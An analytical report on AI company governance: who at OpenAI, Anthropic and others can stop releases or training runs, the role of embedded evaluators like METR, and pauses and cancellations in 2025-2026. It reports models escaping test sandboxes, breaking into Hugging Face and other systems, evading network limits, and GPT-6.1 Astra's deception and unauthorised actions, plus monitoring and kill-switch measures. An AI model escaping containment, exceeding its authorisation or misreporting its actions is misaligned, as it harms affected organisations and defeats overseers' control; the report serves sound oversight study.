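| Review of Opus 4 report, August to October 2025 | Full report, written answers, one staff interview | Read the review first; it changed nothing |
| Review of Opus 4.6 report, February to March 2026 | Full report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto the review; METR reworded one minor point |
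| Assessment of four companies, February to March 2026 | Most capable internal models with their raw reasoning, and private company data | Redact its own information or leave the project without explanation |
| Review of misalignment risks, October 2026 | Internal version of the August report only | Veto or redact the review; it did neither |
| Assessment of research speed, October to November 2026 | Internal research data, forecasts and staff interviews | Redact private information, with METR free to disclose that it had done so |

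The fourth row covers *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was begun before Anthropic changed its terms. Unused vetoes like this one still matter because reviewers may soften criticism to avoid provoking one.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised evaluators permanent access like an employee's. On October 15, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive this access. Six METR employees now have desks, company equipment, internal tools and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

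The consultancy Accenture and the nonprofit SecureBio are also working with Anthropic as evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about building and deploying it, and talk directly to staff, so they can discover problems long before launch. They may also see whether a finding from the company's own red team reached someone responsible for acting on it, which testing the finished model would not show.

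Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides which information falls into those categories. Nolan reported the promise more broadly, as a right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first large assessment under the wider access. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers, which is a real concern when the subject is how to do research faster. METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

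Trust in METR depends on its independence, and METR has been frank about the pressures on that independence. In its assessment of four companies, it offered them the silent exit partly to preserve good relations. It also objected to redactions only when they seemed important enough. In some cases, it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, and it would have nothing to evaluate if it alienated every company, but it is more dependent on the companies than they are on it.

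Financial interests create a similar problem. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. Yet Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture's main business includes helping other firms adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to want customers to trust the models, whether or not the models deserve it. Anthropic acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled source of funding and no standards for evaluators' access or reporting. It aims to propose, by December 15, how governments could help.

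Evaluators need skill as well as access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, argued in October that they need expertise suited to the system they are testing, according to EconoTimes. Someone who tests only a model may miss what it can do with better surrounding software.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners report to a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct. METR's staff can see as much as Anthropic's risk assessors and can publish, but Anthropic makes the decisions. The prospect of publication may still lead managers to fix a weak argument early, as the 2025 correction suggests, though it has less influence when the public can't see the evidence.

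### When more authority helps and when it does harm

A simple model can show how a team's skill and its authority combine. It is only an illustration, and all its figures are invented. Let p be the chance that a system has a serious flaw, d the chance that the team finds it, and f the chance that the team raises a false alarm about a sound system. The company acts on a report with probability a. H is the harm that it avoids by acting on a real flaw, and C is the cost of a needless delay. Then

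Net value = p·d·a·H − (1 − p)·f·a·C.

With p = 0.1, d = 0.6, f = 0.2, H = 100 and C = 2, the team is worth about 1.7 if the company acts on 30% of its reports. If the company acts on 90%, the team is worth about 5.1 with the same findings. Halving d while the company still acts on 90% of reports cuts the value to about 2.4. A powerful team therefore loses much of its potential value if it sees the wrong version of the model or sees it for only a week.

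Both terms contain a, so the formula can also take the form

Net value = a × [p·d·H − (1 − p)·f·C].

More authority does harm when the part in brackets is negative, that is, when

p·d·H < (1 − p)·f·C.

In the example, the left side is 6 and the right side is 0.36, so authority helps by a wide margin. The result would reverse if the harm from the delay exceeded 33, a third of the harm from a serious flaw, or if fewer than about one system in 150 had a serious flaw. A red team with the power to stop every small update to a spelling checker might well do more harm than good. For a new frontier model, authority probably does more good than harm, but nobody knows p or H well enough to be sure.

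Taken literally, the formula implies that a company should act on either all of a team's reports or none. That is because it treats d and f as fixed, while real authority changes how people behave. Engineers may tell the red team less once it can stop their work. Suppose that d falls as authority rises, so that d = 0.6 − 0.4a. The net value is then

5.64a − 4a²,

which peaks at about 2.0 when a is about 0.7, and drops to 1.6 when the company acts on every report. A guaranteed right to see internal data would limit this loss, because the team would depend less on what engineers volunteer. A quick retest or appeal would help in another way, by letting the company reject more false alarms without ignoring more real flaws.

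The formula also counts every flaw the team finds, including those somebody else would have caught. If other tests would have exposed half of them in time, the team's value at a = 0.9 falls from 5.1 to 2.4, the same as if it had found half as many. A company that pays for a second red team should therefore ask it to test areas that the first one doesn't cover.

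## Who can stop a release or a training run

How often a company acts on its red team's reports depends partly on who has the final say. The main developers specify this mostly in their safety frameworks. Under most of these frameworks, specialists test and advise, and senior executives decide. OpenAI's rules on releases are the most detailed, and in 2026 it also began to set out who can stop a training run.

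### OpenAI's rules for releases

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test new frontier models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several departments, which judges whether the model has reached the "High" or "Critical" threshold. A "High" model would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A "Critical" model would create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development as well.

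The group then reviews a report on the safeguards. It can recommend the release, ask for more tests or call for stronger protection. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. They can also decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster" by withholding its opinion.

The Safety Advisory Group has more power over some decisions that come earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model could cause severe harm, and it rules on whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. The ruling on coverage matters because a model outside the framework may never reach the group.

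OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, but a chief executive who rejects a recommendation doesn't have to answer the group in writing. The group is therefore at the second step of the scale, "consulted", on releases. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasons for major releases, which brings the group close to the third step, although the company may shorten or redact what it publishes.

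OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The committee can also delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's (2025) update for the Paris AI summit. This power to delay is stop authority, the fourth step. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured commitments that the committee would stay under the nonprofit foundation and could halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would permit.

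OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework does not change who can stop a release or a training run, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on releases. It does require OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could undermine that judgement. OpenAI must also present material changes to the framework to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, then publish them with reasons within 30 days.

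### OpenAI's rules for training runs

The Preparedness Framework is weaker on training. It calls for a halt to development if a model reaches the Critical level before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but it gives no specialist the right to order one. OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before a model reached that level.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still revising its safety rules in August 2026. By then, one unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and another, Astra, looked as if it might warrant a Critical rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating on September 1, citing the existing framework.

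OpenAI has given on-call staff limited authority to stop training runs and tests. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors runs and tests in which the company's more capable models use tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run or test.

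The pause is the default, so nobody has to prove first that the model is dangerous. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem, and a model could keep running for about an hour before it is paused. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) argues that companies should have to document their safety arguments before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The aim is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those the aviation and nuclear power industries use. OpenAI admits that it can't yet match the rigour of those industries.

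*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's review of training runs. After the team behind a run makes its safety case, another staff member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to the head or vice president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

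OpenAI's guidelines for frontier training make the executive in charge of a run answerable for its safety case and for any incident, including in performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice when it published them and expected to change them.

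Whoever writes the dissent report has the right to a written answer, the third step on the scale. The head of safety has at least stop authority. If the chief executive still makes all final decisions, as the Preparedness Framework provides, a veto stops the run until an appeal is decided. The other two veto-holders lead the research they may have to stop, so they have reason to want it to continue. Neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the red team has a veto of its own.

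OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes protocols for resolving disputes and publishing results. Assessors can use these protocols to press a finding, but that is not the same as having the right to stop a training run.

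### Four other developers

Many companies have rules on when to stop, but fewer give a named person the power to invoke them. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies. All three companies set conditions for halting development and deployment, but said only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The officer also approves training and deployment decisions, so the policy appears to let either person refuse. Before going ahead, they must send the decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the evidence and the comments of internal and external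 reviewers. The trust cannot veto a model and has only indirect power, through its right to elect a majority of the board.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, dropping its earlier promise to hold back, regardless of what competitors did, whenever its safeguards fell short. The new version relied more on regular risk reports and public safety goals. Anthropic argued that if one company paused alone, it might leave AI development to less careful companies. But an officer who wants to stop a training run will find it harder to justify if the policy no longer requires a stop.

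Google DeepMind gives release decisions to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level can go on general release only after an appropriate governance body approves its safety case. The framework lists three candidates: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. In September 2025 the company extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. These councils can stop a release by withholding approval, but their members are mostly senior company staff, and the framework doesn't specify who can overrule them.

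Microsoft and Meta leave the decision with executives. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 requires staff to send their test results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates, who make the final decision. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, the research and product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from several disciplines when needed. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards.

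The table compares these rules, and its last column shows the highest step they clearly assign to someone whose main job is safety or review. The rows for the other four developers describe their 2025 documents, since companies revise these rules often.

| Decision | Who tests | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Written record of disagreement | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
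| OpenAI: release | Internal staff, sometimes outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board; its safety committee can delay a release | Group's reasoning recorded; no duty to publish dissent | 2, close to 3 |
| OpenAI: frontier training run | Training team and monitoring staff | Training team, with a dissent report | Three senior leaders, each with a veto | Chief executive, if the 2025 framework still applies | Dissent and reply in writing; open to the board's committee | 4 (head of safety) |
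| Anthropic | Internal teams | Authors of the capability and safeguards reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, through its general powers | Reviewers' comments go to the board and trust; summaries published | 4 (the officer) |
| Google DeepMind | Internal teams | Team presenting the safety case | Governance council | Not specified | No specific rule | 4 (the council) |
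| Microsoft | Internal teams | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or delegates | Board oversight | No specific rule | 2 |
| Meta | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines | Leadership team | Not specified | No specific rule | 2 |

None of these rules gives a red team its own budget or launch criterion that executives can't take away, which is the fifth step. The closest thing is a threshold that executives have adopted in advance, because a team can cite it later, but executives can also revise it.

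### What makes a written right usable

Staff are more likely to use a written power if objecting doesn't put their post at risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can choose to renew. The company says this balances continuity with fresh perspectives, which is reasonable, but it also lets leadership remove a member who opposed a launch by not renewing their term. A three-year term, with removal only by the board, would make it safer to object.

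Seniority is another source of protection. In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Colleagues would find it hard to ignore an objection from a founder, but a chief science officer also has a stake in the research, which makes him less independent.

A team also needs money and computing power that it doesn't have to request from the people it may obstruct. At OpenAI, leadership is responsible for providing resources for the Preparedness Framework. If a product team pays for testing and its launch is two weeks late, managers can cut tests to save a week. They don't have to reject a safety recommendation, because the testers won't have enough evidence to make one.

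A right of appeal matters most when the chief executive disagrees with a safety recommendation. OpenAI's board committee can demand reports and review decisions, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't give the Safety Advisory Group an explicit right to bring a rejected recommendation to it, so the committee has to know there is something to ask about. A rule that sends every rejected recommendation to the committee before launch would solve this, and it would add almost no work if rejections are rare.

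Staff below these levels need some way to report that the process has failed. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework, and the company promises to investigate reports and correct confirmed breaches. Anthropic's 2025 policy lets staff report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and provides a route to the board for complaints about the officer. Microsoft also accepts anonymous reports and promises protection from retaliation. These channels are more useful to a tester who believes managers skipped a test than to one who thinks they followed the rules but made a dangerous decision.

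### What California and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, how they review those assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively within the company, and which internal governance practices ensure that staff follow the process.

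The law doesn't require a safety committee, an independent officer or a veto, so a company could comply with a framework in which the chief executive decides everything. But a company must follow the framework it publishes, so a promise that a committee will review each release is no longer purely voluntary. A breach can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million. At Anthropic's rate of revenue in the first half of 2026, that is about 16 minutes of sales, so the publicity and the court case are a greater threat to a large developer. The duty to follow the framework also gives lawyers a reason to keep it vague, because a precise promise is easier to break.

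SB 53 is more specific about employees. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. A red-team member who thinks managers buried a serious finding therefore has a legal route to the board, but a quarterly update may reach the board only after the launch.

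The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance by other means.

The Code is more specific than SB 53 about how a company should organise itself. Signatories assign oversight of systemic risk to a board-level body and make managers responsible for particular risks. They also appoint an executive to support and monitor this work, and that executive can't be someone who runs the activities that create the risk, such as research or product development. By this standard, a head of safety is a better choice for this role than a chief scientist. Signatories must also give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, computing power and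 access to information.

The Code also asks signatories to let staff challenge decisions about systemic risk, to give them enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking, and not to retaliate against those who raise concerns. It suggests anonymous surveys to find out whether staff feel able to speak up. A signatory must decide that a model's systemic risks are acceptable before going ahead, and must explain its reasons to the EU's AI Office. As under SB 53, the company itself makes this decision. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a developer to publish the objections of specialists it overruled.

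### The argument over vetoes

Critics argue that a recommendation is not a check on a chief executive who can reject it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, advised readers to expect the company to do whatever its leadership wants. It expressed doubt that the Safety Advisory Group, the board or its committee would object, or would succeed if they did. OpenAI's leaders choose the advisers, receive their advice and decide whether to follow it.

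The commentary also criticized the standard as too vague. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without stating how sure it must be that they work, so an adviser who thinks the evidence is weak can't point to a numerical threshold the company has missed. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided this doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. The commentary approved of those conditions but expressed doubt that OpenAI would keep to them.

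OpenAI held back training in August 2026, which counts against the most cynical version of this view. But its leaders made that choice, so it doesn't show that the advisers could have forced a pause on an unwilling chief executive.

Defenders of the usual arrangement reply that one person has to answer for the result. If several people can block a decision, each can blame the others for a bad one. Defenders also argue that a safety group sees the dangers of a release more clearly than the benefits. For example, a cybersecurity model could help hospitals find weaknesses before criminals do. And a group that can stop work by failing to agree may cause long delays that nobody chose, which OpenAI's rule against filibusters prevents.

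A small calculation shows what three vetoes might gain and cost. Suppose each reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of sound training runs and fails to notice the danger in 40% of dangerous ones. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them blocks a sound run is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%,

and the chance that all three let a dangerous run through is

0.4³ ≈ 6%,

compared with 40% for a single reviewer. A company would probably accept that trade, since the team can usually revise its plan and resubmit it, while a dangerous run may do harm that nobody can undo.

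But the three reviewers read the same safety case. Suppose the case leaves out the decisive evidence for 30% of dangerous runs, so that none of the reviewers can spot the problem. They then let through

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4³ ≈ 34%

of dangerous runs, and a single reviewer lets through 58%. The vetoes still help, though much less than before. To improve further, the company would need better evidence, which is the purpose of the dissent report. A fourth veto would reduce the 34% only to about 32%.

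Vetoes may also lead testers to wait for certainty before reporting an ambiguous result, because it could stop a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An automatic pause reduces this problem because staff don't have to accuse anyone, only admit that they can't yet explain the alarm. It works for security alerts, which can have a clear trigger and a short deadline. Such a rule would be harder to write for a suspicion that a model is hiding its goals.

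A veto also affects who gets the job. An independent expert who finds 60% of serious flaws and persuades the chief executive half the time prevents 30% of them. If the post carries a veto, a chief executive who fears delays may choose someone more accommodating, who blocks only the worst 20%. The company would then prevent fewer serious flaws with the veto than without it. The case for giving safety staff a veto therefore depends partly on who appoints them. If the board made the appointment and fixed the term, the chief executive would have less chance to choose a compliant candidate.

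Much of the dispute comes from treating a veto as permanent. A company could instead let the head of the red team stop a launch for five working days. The chief executive could overrule the objection during that time, but only in a signed statement to the board's safety committee, which would have another five days to step in. One executive would remain accountable, and the disagreement would end within two weeks. This would meet the defenders' main objections with modest drawbacks. The critics would get a dated record of who raised the problem and who accepted the risk, but less than they want, because a board as eager to launch as the chief executive could still let the launch go ahead.

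## Internal findings that delayed, restricted or cancelled a model

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly held back a model or a training run after tests or incidents exposed a problem. These decisions are the best public evidence that internal findings can change a release or a roadmap. Most public information about them comes from the companies' own announcements, and no public account describes a red team stopping a launch that executives wanted. The closest case is a training run that an OpenAI review team ended in September 2026.

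### Two precautions at Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. After testing the model, the company could no longer rule out that it would significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic hadn't shown that the model could do this, but its policy at the time required the stricter safeguards unless tests showed that a model didn't need them. The company added filters to block dangerous questions and answers about such weapons, and tightened its protection of the model's weights against theft.

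The finding came from Anthropic's own testing programme, and the policy left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The testers didn't need a veto, because the policy already specified how to treat an unclear result. The decision also cost Anthropic fairly little revenue, because the launch went ahead and few paying customers ask about weapons of this kind.

A month later, in June 2025, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and expanded its testing as its models approached the "High" threshold in biology, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The two companies used different tests but became worried within weeks of each other, most likely because the models had improved. Anthropic would probably have added safeguards in 2025 no matter who ran its tests, though perhaps not for this model.

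In April 2026 Anthropic went further and kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model found unknown security flaws in software already in use and worked out how to exploit them without human direction. It also got out of a closed test environment, emailed a researcher about its escape and posted public messages that nobody had asked for. Anthropic limited access to approved partners, who would use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. It named twelve launch partners and offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

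About 17 researchers wrote the technical paper that accompanied the announcement, so it is unusually easy to tell who produced the evidence, but harder to tell who decided to restrict the model. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the plan in public. Two months earlier, Anthropic had softened its promise to pause over dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The restriction therefore looks like executives choosing to act on their researchers' evidence rather than testers using a formal power.

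Sceptics could compare the restriction of Mythos Preview to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because of fears about misuse that turned out to be overstated. The Next Web reports that many people now regard the GPT-2 release as a public relations exercise, but argues that Mythos Preview was different because Anthropic was describing what the model had already done in tests, whereas OpenAI had been predicting what people might do with GPT-2. That is a good reason to believe Anthropic's finding, but the restriction also gave the company a close relationship with large customers and a great deal of publicity, which could have benefited it commercially. Serving a small group of partners takes less computing power than serving the public, although there is no direct evidence that this affected the decision.

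Amodei said other companies would build equally powerful models, and Anthropic planned to offer the restricted capabilities more widely once it had developed better safeguards.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced restrictions on work with one model, and on August 18 it disclosed a wider pause in training.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release.

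The other reason was Astra, a model not involved in the break-in. After several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity abilities. The next day it announced that it was pausing any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required this slowdown.

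OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the two-week pause ended. It restarted the run on August 28, ten days after disclosing the pause, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. OpenAI has not said when the hold began, so its full length is unclear.

The break-in probably caused the training pause, while the tests caused the extra restrictions on Astra. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI wrote on September 1 that the two-week pause had followed the break-in, and *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the pause to July. If the July date is right, the pause began before the testers reached their conclusion about Astra.

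Internal scrutiny succeeded only in the tests. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents had been co-operating for months before the break-in, apparently without the company's knowledge. OpenAI had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest.

Executives applied a written rule to Astra, but they still had to judge for themselves whether the model had reached the Critical level and which work was safe to continue. There is no sign that a tester or a safety committee forced them to pause training. On August 18 the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field needed shared standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

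The pause led to lasting changes. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and testing that involves tool use by models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, its best public model at the time. It also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems, and applied its main alignment techniques at more stages of training.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% overhead. At that rate, a ten-week training run that used all its computing to run the model would take twelve weeks without extra chips. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI took in about $15 million in revenue every five hours in the second quarter.

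The pause itself must have cost more, but OpenAI has given no figure. It committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, so two weeks of all its computing would cost roughly $1.9 billion. The pause cost far less than that, because it affected only some of the work and OpenAI could use the freed chips for something else.

OpenAI released Astra in early September as GPT-6 Astra, after confirming the Critical rating and judging the safeguards good enough. It limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, designed after the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of cases.

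The delay gave staff two more weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, but Astra would probably have behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol without it. OpenAI credits several long-running alignment projects, some of which changed how it pre-trained the model.

### Anthropic's pause in the same summer

Anthropic at first said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published on August 19. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The pause followed incidents from late July, so it may have been under way when Anthropic made its earlier statement.

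The UK's AI Security Institute, an outside body, was involved in finding the problem. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the institute. Anthropic also searched the records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had reached real systems, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. Two affected companies learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them. This internal search was useful, but it came after the intrusions.

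Anthropic then built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and alerts a person, and it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April, before these incidents, which may have made the later repairs faster. Here too, executives seem to have based their decision to pause on the evidence they had at the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that companies needed predictable rules that outsiders could verify, instead of deciding case by case.

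### A second pause and a cancelled model

On September 20, 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's restricted training environments got around its network limits and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. The reviewers ended the run after two and a half hours, according to *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026).

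This is the clearest case of staff using authority they had been given in writing. They stopped the run under the 30-minute rule from August, but at least an hour and a half later than the rule implied. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. If so, the staff had the authority to stop the run but no reliable way to do it, a problem no one could find by reading the policy.

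The power covered one run. Five days later, on September 25, OpenAI began a wider pause, halting training, testing and tool use for its latest models. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers continued as normal. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI will not restart the run in which the agent escaped. The agent escaped even though its training had already penalised escapes of this kind, so OpenAI planned a new run with additional alignment measures.

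A few hours before the pause, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. TechSpot notes that OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the escape on September 20. The disclosure may still have affected the timing, since OpenAI waited five days after the escape to pause training, which is a long time if the escape alone made further training unsafe.

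OpenAI would end the pause "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", Condon reported. It set no date and expected to pause again in future. The pause probably ended, at least partly, before OpenAI released its next major model in the autumn, unless that model was almost finished in September.

Three days later, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back.

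Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. Weak results on both are more worrying than on either alone. If an agent deletes a file without permission but admits it, the user can restore the file, whereas if it conceals the deletion, the user may not find out until the backup has expired.

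These results also show why a company can't rely on an earlier model's good behaviour. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model in September, and a model from the same line behaved worse within the month. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, explained that GPT-6.1 was meant to be much better at working without human help. That would have made unauthorised actions more likely to matter and harder for a user to notice.

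In this case, internal tests found the problem before the model's release, and the company cancelled the launch as a result. This makes it the best example so far of a finding that changed a release. But the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on releases. Jain's prominent role in explaining the cancellation suggests that managers took the safety staff seriously, though it doesn't show that Jain made the decision. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI also published guidelines that let the head of safety veto a training run but not a release, so the cancellation looks like executives acting on advice.

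Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision but disliked how OpenAI had reached it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with unreliable brakes. Baronchelli also noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without the scores or the pass mark, outsiders can't tell how strict the standard was or how far GPT-6.1 fell short of it.

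OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. Epoch AI was already comparing it with rival models on that date.

### Anthropic's delay of November 30, 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its latest frontier model by six weeks. The company had found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm, were not yet good enough for a more capable model. It was also concerned that the model might take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Johnson reported that Anthropic could extend the delay if progress was still unsatisfactory by January.

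Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of the model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. This restriction may set Anthropic back more than the delay to sales. METR estimated that AI had roughly doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, so researchers who can't freely use the best model may take longer to build the next one. A company interested only in its reputation could have delayed the public launch without restricting its staff.

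The delay to sales is also expensive. Anthropic has $70.7 billion in purchase and lease obligations due within a year, which averages about $8 billion every six weeks. Its existing models use some of the computing that this money pays for, so only part of the $8 billion is a cost of the delay.

Amodei wrote that "we found" the filters inadequate, which suggests internal testing but does not identify a team. METR's staff had been working inside the company with employee-like access since October, and they or another evaluator may have raised the problem first. Amodei's explanation does not indicate that the Responsible Scaling Officer refused approval or that anyone else used a formal power. He presents the delay as the company's choice, and the same executives will decide in January whether the filters have improved enough.

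### What else could explain the decisions

The table roughly rates how well each rival explanation fits, based on timing and what the company stood to gain. "Strong" means the explanation could account for much of the decision, even if the internal finding was real.

| Decision | Incidents already public | Political pressure | Scarce computing power | Commercial advantage | Successor nearly ready |
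|---|---|---|---|---|---|
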